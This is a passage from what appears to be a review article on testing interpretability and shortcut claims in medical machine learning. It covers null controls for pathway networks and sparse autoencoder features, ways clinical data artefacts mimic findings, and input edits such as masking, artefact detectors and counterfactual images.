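Claims about knowledge that the developers built into the network need a different control. For example, Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that networks wired according to pathway databases can give stable importance scores even when trained on shuffled outcomes. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the real pathways with random ones that had equally few connections, and retrained each network 20 times. None of the 15 networks they analysed predicted significantly better with real pathways, and three predicted better with random ones.

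The randomly wired networks also recovered known disease genes. In DeepKEGG, a cancer model, 21 of the top 100 features were related to tumours with real pathways and 20 with random ones. In PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, genes from a database of Alzheimer's research had significantly higher scores with both real and random pathways.

Unlike Grundy's untrained networks, these networks were trained on data from real patients. They could find disease genes because the data contain the signal. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the network found the genes by using the pathways built into its connections, but not against the genes' link to the disease.

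### Three rates for judging a test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) treats the problem more generally, starting with an example from physics. A simplified description of a complicated system should be able to predict its own future values, a property called closure. A description that assigns zero to every state does this perfectly, because its future values are also zero, but it is useless. In an experiment on 129 chaotic systems, this description passed a closure test on 124 and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors. It failed every time on a test of whether it preserved chosen measurements of the original system.

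The paper defines three rates for judging a test of this kind:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the deliberately empty ones, that also pass an independent test of something the claim implies.

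In a set of systems with known answers, 47 of 72 empty candidates passed a test of closure alone, a null acceptance rate of 0.65. When the test also required preserved measurements, none of the 72 passed and all 24 genuine candidates did. The acceptance rate for genuine candidates is needed because a test that rejects everything also has a null acceptance rate of zero. In Grundy's study, the untrained networks and the ranking by average activity both passed the enrichment test, so enrichment is a poor test of learning however many signatures it finds.

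A low null acceptance rate is still not enough, as the paper's experiment with sparse autoencoders shows. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly, much as they name a gene list after the pathway that appears in it.

Earlier studies had already given reasons to doubt these names. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found that autoencoders with parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores even when the language model under study had random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different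 Features* (2025) found that features were often easy to interpret even when they appeared in one training run but not another.

The experiment in *Null Controls* used four autoencoders trained on two small language models. It matched each feature with the next word (or piece of a word) that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the match if the enrichment was more than fourfold. It then tested four kinds of null feature on each autoencoder: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 nulls were rejected, but none scored above 1.2, far below the threshold, and *Null Controls* acknowledges that this set of nulls "tests little".

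For the independent test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each autoencoder and removed each one's contribution to the language model. If a feature really serves to predict a certain word, removing it should harm the prediction of that word more than the prediction of others:

S = (increase in error on the word − increase in error elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

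A feature passed the ablation test if S was above 1.96 and the error on its own word rose. Controls were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different word. Of the 405 features that could be compared this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the features accepted on that basis failed the ablation test.

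Some of those failures may be real effects that the ablation test missed. To check, the researchers removed directions that they had calculated should affect the chosen word. On the smaller language model, the test detected 90% of these, but only 40% of the enriched features passed, so missed effects probably explain few of the failures there. On the larger model, the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, so the check was uninformative. A second test, which switched features on where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The other 30% were strongly enriched but showed no sign of the expected effect. The concepts tested were single words, which are much simpler than a disease pathway, so the exact rates may not apply to medicine.

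### The controls that a claim of agreement needs

The right controls depend on what else could have produced the match.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained copies of the network | The inputs and the architecture produce the match without training |
| Copies trained on shuffled outcomes | The match does not depend on the outcome |
| A ranking by average activity | The most active genes are simply the best known |
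| Random genes, matched for number and activity | Any similar set of genes would match |
| Random pathways with equally few connections | The biological wiring contributes nothing |
| Ablation of top inputs and of matched inputs | The model does not rely on the matched inputs |

Each control needs enough repeats to show its spread, since an average such as 14.9 doesn't reveal how often chance comes close to 54. A simple p-value is

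p = (1 + number of controls that match at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

With nine untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With 19 it is 0.05, and with the 1,000 random gene sets that Venet and colleagues used, it is about 0.001.

Researchers should also include cases in which the match is genuine, to check that their tests can detect it. In real biology, the full set of correct answers is rarely known. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) calls lists of marker genes "only partial references" and therefore uses synthetic data in which every regulatory link is known, although the biology is simpler.

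If a match passes these controls, the researcher can say that the model relies on the known markers and learned to do so from the outcomes. The relationship may still not hold outside the dataset, since the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model would probably pass the same controls.

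## How do data artefacts come to look like findings?

Before a patient's illness becomes a row in a dataset, people treat the patient, decide which tests to order, take measurements, keep records, label the outcome and choose which patients to include. Any of these steps can create a pattern that has little to do with the illness. The pattern is in the data, so retraining the model or switching to another attribution method won't remove it. Researchers therefore have to find out where it came from.

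| Stage | Question to ask about a surprising pattern |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Did patients with this input receive different care? |
| Decision to test | What made somebody order the test? |
| Measurement | Did patients with and without the outcome go through the same machines and sites? |
| Recording | Do the linked entries come from the same source of records? |
| Labelling | Who decided that the outcome had occurred, and what did they already know? |
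| Selection | What did people have to do, or survive, to enter the dataset? |

### Treatment

Treatment can change the outcome itself, as intensive care may have done for pneumonia patients with asthma. It can also leave a trace that reveals the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by draining the trapped air through a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains among the documented examples of shortcuts in medical imaging. A network that responds to the drain will do well on archived X-rays if many of the patients had already been treated, but it will do badly on the new patients who need the diagnosis, because they have no drain yet.

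An attribution may not reveal the problem, because the drain lies close to the collapsed lung and a coarse heat map will highlight roughly the area a radiologist would. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) instead sorts its test X-rays by whether they show a collapsed lung and whether they show a drain, to measure accuracy on untreated patients separately.

### The decision to test

A test result appears in a patient's record only if somebody thought the test worth ordering. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, simply having an order on record was significantly associated with whether the patient was alive about three years later. Patients who had the test usually had lower odds of survival, but for 22 tests their odds were higher.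 These included cholesterol tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

The time at which a blood test is ordered can matter more for predicting survival than whether the result is abnormal. Of the patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. A doctor who overlooked the timing might suspect a flaw in a model that treated the normal count as more dangerous.

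Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival. Of the 174 tests for which either kind of information helped, timing was the better predictor for 118. Each model used only one type of test, along with age, sex and race, so this doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than a full set of results.

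Researchers have mistaken this kind of artefact for a biological effect. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour rhythm in critically ill patients' blood glucose that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

If orders carry so much information, a model might predict well from doctors' behaviour alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested this on 42.9 million American hospital admissions. Their model received patients' demographic and admission details and the itemised charges from the first day, such as "troponin test" or "chest X-ray", but no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared its AUC with the best published figures for models that used full records:

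| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For deaths, the two sets of figures are further apart than Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest when they call them close. The charges model would rate a random survivor as at higher risk than a random patient who died 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the full-record model. The models also came from different hospitals. Even equal accuracy would not prove that full-record models rely on doctors' decisions, because doctors respond to the patient's physiology, so their decisions and the physiological measurements carry overlapping information. The result does show that a model can reach a fairly high AUC without any physiological measurements, so accuracy at that level is weak evidence that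 a model has learned physiology.

The difference matters when a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor is reassured, but a model that has learned to respond to the order may still predict a high risk.

A warning system has to work before doctors suspect anything, and some systems may not. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a commercial model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators left out predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An updated version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, which fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators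 left out predictions made after the first relevant order. Yang and colleagues warn that such cut-offs also change which patients and moments are included in the calculation, so the size of the drop does not measure how much the model depended on doctors' judgement.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, used 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients to predict complications over the next two years. Tests taken shortly before a diagnosis may belong to the investigation that led to it, so the researchers repeated the evaluation without complications recorded in the first 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. Predictions for all eight groups of outcomes remained better than chance whichever period was excluded, so last-minute investigations can't explain all of the accuracy. Closer monitoring over many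 months could still explain some of it, because the model receives a separate entry for each day with a test, and the number of entries reflects how often doctors tested the patient.

### Measurement

Images differ between machines and sites, for example in contrast, patient positioning and printed labels. Patients also aren't assigned to machines at random. Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and Kelly and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to associate portable machines with pneumonia.

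*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is an early demonstration of how much a fracture detector can rely on information other than the fracture. The network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78, and the researchers could also identify the scanner model perfectly from the same images. When they tested the network on patients with and without fractures who were matched for traits such as age, sex and recent falls, the AUC was 0.67. When they also matched for hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the network did no better than chance (AUC 0.52), whereas one that recognised the fractures themselves would still have told the groups apart.

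By contrast, the same article reports that another team's hip fracture network had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching, although the matching used fewer variables. So networks don't always depend on shortcuts, even for the same task. One possible reason is that Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the fractures while preserving the marks of the scanner.

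### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

It should be impossible to tell from a knee X-ray whether someone avoids drinking beer or eating refried beans. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a small, standard image network, to attempt each task. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project whose participants had also answered questions about their diet.

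The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, but the researchers wrote that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

The images contained plenty of other information. In a separate conference paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and found that the centres differed markedly in their patients and outcomes. NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reports that the networks predicted diet from race, sex, the city and the scanner model. A network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

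A centre alone can produce an AUC of this size. Imagine two centres with equal numbers of patients. At the first, 60% of patients avoid beer, and at the second, 30% do. Two-thirds of all the avoiders then come from the first centre, but only 36% of the other patients do. A network that recognises the centre and nothing else has an AUC of

½ × (1 + 0.67 − 0.36) = 0.65

which is slightly higher than the real result for beans.

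Only some of the routes that NHPR lists are data artefacts. The centre and the scanner are, because their link to diet depends on who went where for an X-ray. Sex is an ordinary confounder here. Men and women differ in both their knees and their drinking habits, so a link between knees and beer that is due to sex would probably appear in other datasets too, and testing the network at a new hospital might not expose the confounding.

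The researchers tried to eliminate the influence of shortcuts such as the site and the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as "only marginally successful", because the networks learned other patterns instead. Similarly, the cancer classifiers stayed accurate until researchers had removed some 800 top-ranked genes.

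It is harder to say which of these patterns the beer network relied on. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the researchers' caution that a network that can learn a variable, such as the year, may not use it when trained for another task.

If the same network had predicted heart disease from the same X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, the researchers could have reported that it worked on patients outside the training data, even after they adjusted for site and manufacturer. They could have added a heat map that highlighted the joint and a paragraph about inflammation, which affects both joints and arteries. Reviewers might well have accepted this as a new sign of heart disease. The adjustment's failure to remove the shortcuts would even have made the result look robust.

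That evidence would have been no better than the evidence for beer, since the knee study shows that a shortcut can easily produce an AUC of 0.73. The beer target was so implausible that everyone looked for another explanation. When the target is plausible, researchers don't get that warning and have to supply the missing evidence some other way. But dismissing every such claim would be just as wrong, since research on knee pain has found signals in X-rays that the standard grading misses.

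### Hospital marks in newer networks

Pathologists' images have the same problem, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Pathology foundation models are large networks, trained on huge collections of tissue images, that researchers adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that all ten strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy from all but one.

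As with the year of a knee X-ray, this does not prove that the models use the centre to diagnose cancer, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states. The errors are better evidence. When classifiers built on the ten models got the type of cancer wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another type from the same centre.

Attempts to remove the hospital's marks have worked better here than in the knee study. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment on one model that cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), additional training made every model tested more robust to differences between centres.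 A likely reason is that cancer is visible in tissue, so a network can still learn to detect it without the hospital's marks, whereas drinking beer leaves no known trace in the knee. But hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, so forcing a model to ignore the hospital can also remove real information.

### Recording

The way records are put together can make unrelated diseases look linked. Suppose researchers follow 2,000 people but have hospital records for only 1,000 of them, and heart attacks and septicaemia (blood poisoning) appear only in those records. In both halves, 10% of people have a heart attack and 4% later develop septicaemia, and the two are unrelated. The dataset then shows 100 people with a recorded heart attack, of whom four (4%) have septicaemia, and 1,900 without one, of whom 36 (1.9%) do. Heart attacks seem to double the risk of septicaemia because both diagnoses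 depend on having hospital records.

Something similar happened with Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The diagnoses came from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals and registries, and some sources were missing for some people and periods.

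Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Shapley values showed that diseases from the same source influenced each other's predictions more strongly than diseases from different sources.

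Some of this is surely real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker than people who haven't. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some links may reflect true clusters of disease but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of incomplete data. They also warn against reading the links as causal. The model did nearly as well on 1.9 million people in Denmark, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.69 in the corresponding British test. This suggests that many of its patterns are real, but an average over hundreds of diseases can't show whether any particular link is. A researcher who finds an unexpected pair of diseases in the Shapley values should first check whether both diagnoses come from the same source.

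Artefacts can come from the way records are made as well as from gaps between sources. Agniel and colleagues note that the date on a diabetes code is when the disease was diagnosed rather than when it began. *EHR2Path* (2025) acknowledges that its model, which predicts the next entry in a patient's record, learns a mixture of the patient's condition and the hospital's habits of measurement and documentation.

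### Labelling

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it often depends on what somebody looked for. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. Suppose that 10% of patients at every clinic are depressed, but clinics with the incentive detect 8% and the others detect 4%. A model will learn that patients at clinics with the incentive have twice the risk. If the clinic's name is not among the inputs, the model may use something correlated with it, such as the neighbourhood, and a researcher may then propose a theory about why living there causes depression.

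Labels can also be recorded late. After surgery on the pancreas, digestive fluid may leak from the wound. The consensus definition of this complication involves a fixed day after the operation, so the recorded time may come days after the surgeon first became concerned, as Yang and colleagues point out. A model that raises the alarm a day before the recorded time may only have picked up the extra tests that the surgeon had already ordered, even though it seems to have detected the leak early. Deleting those orders from the inputs does not correct the late label. Yang and colleagues recommend supporting a claim of early detection with an independent reference, such as reviewers who judge the patient's state at each point using only the information available by then.

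### Selection into the dataset

Researchers often leave out patients with few records, because missing values make modelling difficult. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, showed that this selects for sicker patients. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

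Such a rule can make a harmless condition look protective. For example, a mild thyroid disorder might require regular blood tests but have no effect on other illnesses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with the disorder are seriously ill, and all 1,000 have enough tests to enter the dataset. Of 1,000 people without the disorder, 100 are seriously ill and enter the dataset, but only 100 of the 900 healthy people have enough tests. In the dataset, 10% of people with the disorder are seriously ill, compared with 50% of those without it. The disorder and serious illness both increase the number of tests, which makes that number a collider, and the researchers have selected people on it.

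Artefacts can also arise because people must survive long enough to enter a dataset. UK Biobank recruited most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70, so nobody who died before recruitment could take part. Mortality in the data is therefore zero before recruitment and jumps afterwards. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model may attribute this jump to unrelated variables recorded at recruitment.

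The early COVID-19 X-ray models are the extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed a typical training set of the time. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two collections, including the style of the letters marking the left or right side of the body, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

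The loss of performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which counts against the explanation that published images show unusually obvious disease. They also found that the half of the performance that remained did not all come from signs of disease, since a network can recognise a patient's sex in any hospital's X-rays and use it wherever infection rates differ between men and women.

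*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that few of the many models from that period did well in clinical tests. One model that reached routine use had learned from a more varied collection of images. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (2021) reports that, before the model went live, its AUC was 0.80 on later patients and 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside institutions. In live use at 12 American hospitals, its AUC was 0.70 and held steady for 19 weeks. The outside tests predicted its live performance better than the test on later patients did. Shortcuts that work in every hospital could still have contributed to the steady 0.70.

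## Which changes to the input reveal what the model relies on?

The knee X-ray study could not establish which of the many possible shortcuts its networks relied on. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can change that feature in the input, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. Unlike the deletion tests described earlier, which remove whatever an attribution ranks highest, this test doesn't depend on an attribution being correct.

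### Hiding the anatomy

The simplest targeted test is to cover the part of the image where the disease should be visible. If the model still predicts well, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with five conditions to predict. They made five versions of each image: the whole picture, the lungs alone, everything except the lungs, and two more that hid the lungs' shape by using a rectangle around them instead of their exact outline. They then trained separate networks on each version.

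The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions when the whole rectangle was blanked out. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam did worse on every condition (0.60 to 0.77), so the networks used information beyond these three facts. Networks trained on whole images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

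Hiding the lungs does not hide every sign of disease, since the heart lies between them and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond their outline. To check how many signs remained, Sourget and colleagues gave some of the masked images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The networks were therefore using something that a radiologist would not, although it could include real signs of disease too faint for people to see.

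The second task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the hollow, or cup, at its centre. With 1,345 photographs from three kinds of camera, the results were:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| The disc, cut out exactly | 0.78 |
| A rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
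| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

A sound model should also produce this pattern, because hiding the disc hides the signal. The researchers then enlarged the visible window for one group of patients at a time, either those with glaucoma or the healthy ones. For networks trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. These networks seem to have learned to use disc size, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Masking did not reveal this shortcut because it lies inside the region the model is supposed to use.

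Even the second test leaves some doubt. Enlarging the window keeps the disc the same size but uncovers a ring of surrounding tissue that was absent from the training images, and the networks may have responded to that ring.

### Detectors for a single artefact

Masking is no use against a suspect that is spread over the whole image, such as contrast or sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, written in response to the failed COVID-19 models, proposed training a network to detect one such artefact and nothing else. For sharpness, the procedure was:

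1. Split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves and change the sharpness of one half.
2. Train a network to tell the halves apart. None of the images shows disease, so the network can only learn sharpness.
3. Run the network on a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative cases come from the same hospitals and months. It should fail, with an AUC near 0.5.
4. Change the sharpness of the positive cases in that dataset and run the network again. It should now succeed, with an AUC near 1.

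The third step is there in case the disease itself alters the sharpness of an X-ray. Detectors for sharpness and contrast both passed, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 in the third step and 1.00 in the fourth.

The researchers then applied the detectors to other COVID-19 datasets. In the popular public dataset COVIDx, sharpness alone separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast alone with an AUC of 0.81. In three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. One trained on the cleaner data from step 3 scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

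These detectors are run on a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it, so they show that a shortcut is available, but they don't show whether a particular classifier uses it. The COVIDx classifier's collapse fits the explanation, but that dataset may well contain other shortcuts.

*SHORTKIT-ML* instead examines a trained model's internal representation of each image, combining over 20 methods of checking whether a named attribute such as sex or race can be detected there. Its tests on artificial data suggest that relying on one method is risky. Of 12 methods, three flagged a shortcut in every dataset that had none, four never flagged one, and the other five gave results that depended on the data. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss a weak shortcut that only five methods flagged.

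### Adding the suspect

To find out whether a trained model uses an artefact, a researcher can add it to images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for this purpose:

score = P(the model predicts class j with the artefact added | it predicted another class without it)

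Suppose a model estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and every X-ray of a younger child in its training data had a hospital tag. The researcher takes 200 X-rays that the model assigns to older groups and pastes the tag onto each. If the model then assigns 180 of them to the youngest group, the score is 180/200, or 0.9. A model that ignores the tag should score close to 0.

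Adding a disease to an image is harder than pasting on a tag. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the person's anatomy. The user supplies the X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass". A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist reviewed 800 edited images without seeing the descriptions and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the intended finding was present in 89 to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they appeared less reliably.

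Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added one finding at a time and recorded how four published models changed their predictions for the others. All four changed predictions that the added finding should not have affected. Even Ark+, the least affected model, raised its predictions for every other finding when a lung mass was added, typically by 20 to 58 percentile points. They conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness. This helps on ordinary data, because very ill patients often have several conditions at once, but it makes a model poor at identifying which disease a patient has.

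### Did the edit change only what it should?

The main objection to this kind of experiment is that the editing model may alter more than the researcher intended. When Cooke and colleagues added fluid in the lungs, 92% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes such fluid. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50% of images after each of the other edits. If the predictive model then gives a higher prediction of an enlarged heart, it may be right. Predictions of hernia also rose, and the unintended change to the heart is a less likely explanation for that.

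Some unintended changes may be invisible to people. RoentMod is built on an older generator, RoentGen, and the contrast detector described above separated RoentGen's wholly synthetic X-rays from real ones very well (its AUC was 0.05, equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed). RoentMod starts from a real X-ray instead, and Cooke and colleagues found no major shift in the overall distribution of brightness. They accept, however, that their edits may contain subtle changes that people reading the X-rays can't see. The risk varies with the type of image. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of edited retinal images, experts could not tell edited colour photographs from real ones, but they identified edited cross-sectional scans more often than expected by chance.

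A useful control would be a sham edit, in which the researcher runs X-rays through the same editor without adding a finding. If the predictions still rose, the editing process would be causing the rise.

A different kind of check is to retrain the model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real and edited X-rays together, and most of the unwanted responses disappeared. Accuracy at outside hospitals improved for most findings, which suggests that the responses had been making predictions worse. But the new model tended to make the opposite mistake, underpredicting a finding when another was present, because each edited image in its training set had only one finding added.

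### Letting the classifier determine the edit

RoentMod tests a finding the researcher names. To make a counterfactual image, the researcher instead specifies the output, for example "benign" rather than "malignant", and a generator alters the image until the classifier gives that output. People then describe what has changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, did this for five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. For each classifier, the researchers trained generators that turn a photograph into a pair of images, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. They compared the two images with each other rather than with the original, so that any change the generator makes to every image would cancel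 out. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which image was which, examined thousands of these images. They recorded which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

For every classifier, the most frequent difference was how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions usually raised the predicted risk, as they would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, and only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument whose images were not in its training data. The dermatologists also noted many differences in the skin around the lesion, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint. The predictions of Scanoma, one of the apps, most closely matched the dermatologists' judgements of which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

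Heat maps would probably not have shown most of this. Su-In Lee, the senior researcher, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that they are sufficient for many purposes but unsuited to dermatology, where the relevant attributes overlap and appear as textures and tones. A pink tint, for example, covers the whole image, so there is no specific area for a heat map to highlight.

The tint was also one of the few attributes the researchers could change without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. As in the counterfactual pairs, DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant. This is strong evidence that the tint itself affects the predictions, because a colour formula can't accidentally add hair or darken a lesion. The finding also suggests that different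 lighting or a different camera could change a patient's result.

Other findings are ambiguous. For example, darker surrounding skin tended to raise the predicted risk, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The darkening in the generated images may represent a darker skin tone, a dimmer room or a different camera setting, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which. All three possibilities are worrying, but they need different remedies.

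### Separating stain from tissue

Counterfactual images can also help to measure how far a pathology classifier relies on the stain. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, present a tool called MoPaDi that makes counterfactual slides. It works in three steps. An encoder turns a small square of the slide into 512 numbers, z. The tool shifts these numbers in the direction d that most increases the classifier's score for the desired class:

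new z = z + α × 512 × d

where α sets the size of the shift. An image generator then turns the new numbers back into a picture, using the original as a guide so that unrelated details stay the same.

The researchers applied it to a classifier for microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair in some bowel cancers. Three pathologists compared slides before and after editing and found that edits that raised the score removed glands and increased solid growth and mucus. A cell count also showed more immune cells. The literature links all of these changes to the condition. Three other classifiers, built on different pathology models, also responded to the edits in the intended direction, so the effect was not specific to the original classifier.

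Many edited slides had changed colour as well. To measure how much the colour mattered, the researchers made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue and the new stain, and one with the new tissue and the original stain. They then split the change in score as a Shapley value does for two inputs. Suppose the original scores −3, the hybrid with only the new stain −2, the hybrid with only the new tissue 4, and the fully edited image 6. The contributions are:

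- stain: ½ × [(−2 − (−3)) + (6 − 4)] = 1.5
- tissue: ½ × [(4 − (−3)) + (6 − (−2))] = 7.5

For 108 patients, edits towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9 logits, with median contributions of 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from stain. The classifier therefore relied mainly on something other than the stain. "Tissue" here means everything the stain transfer left unchanged, which would presumably include a difference in focus between two scanners. Žigutytė and colleagues also point out that the transfer does not separate stain and structure perfectly.

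Features that an edit leaves unchanged can also be informative. When MoPaDi edited images of one type of lung cancer, squamous cell carcinoma, to turn them into another, adenocarcinoma, some edited images kept features typical of the squamous type. The classifier still changed its prediction, so it probably gave those features little weight.

### A test with a known answer

In real images, nobody knows exactly how much a feature ought to change the output. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FunnyNodules*, avoid this problem with artificial images of lung nodules. A program draws each nodule from six attributes, such as size, brightness and spiculation (how spiky its edge is), and a fixed rule turns the attributes into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers can then redraw the same nodule with one attribute changed and compare the model's response with the rule:

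Δ = average of [prediction with the attribute at its maximum − prediction with it at its minimum]

Raising spiculation from 1 to 5 changed the score of one model, HierViT, by 1.628 on average. The true rule gives a change of 1.4, so the model had learned the right direction but overestimated the effect by about 16%.

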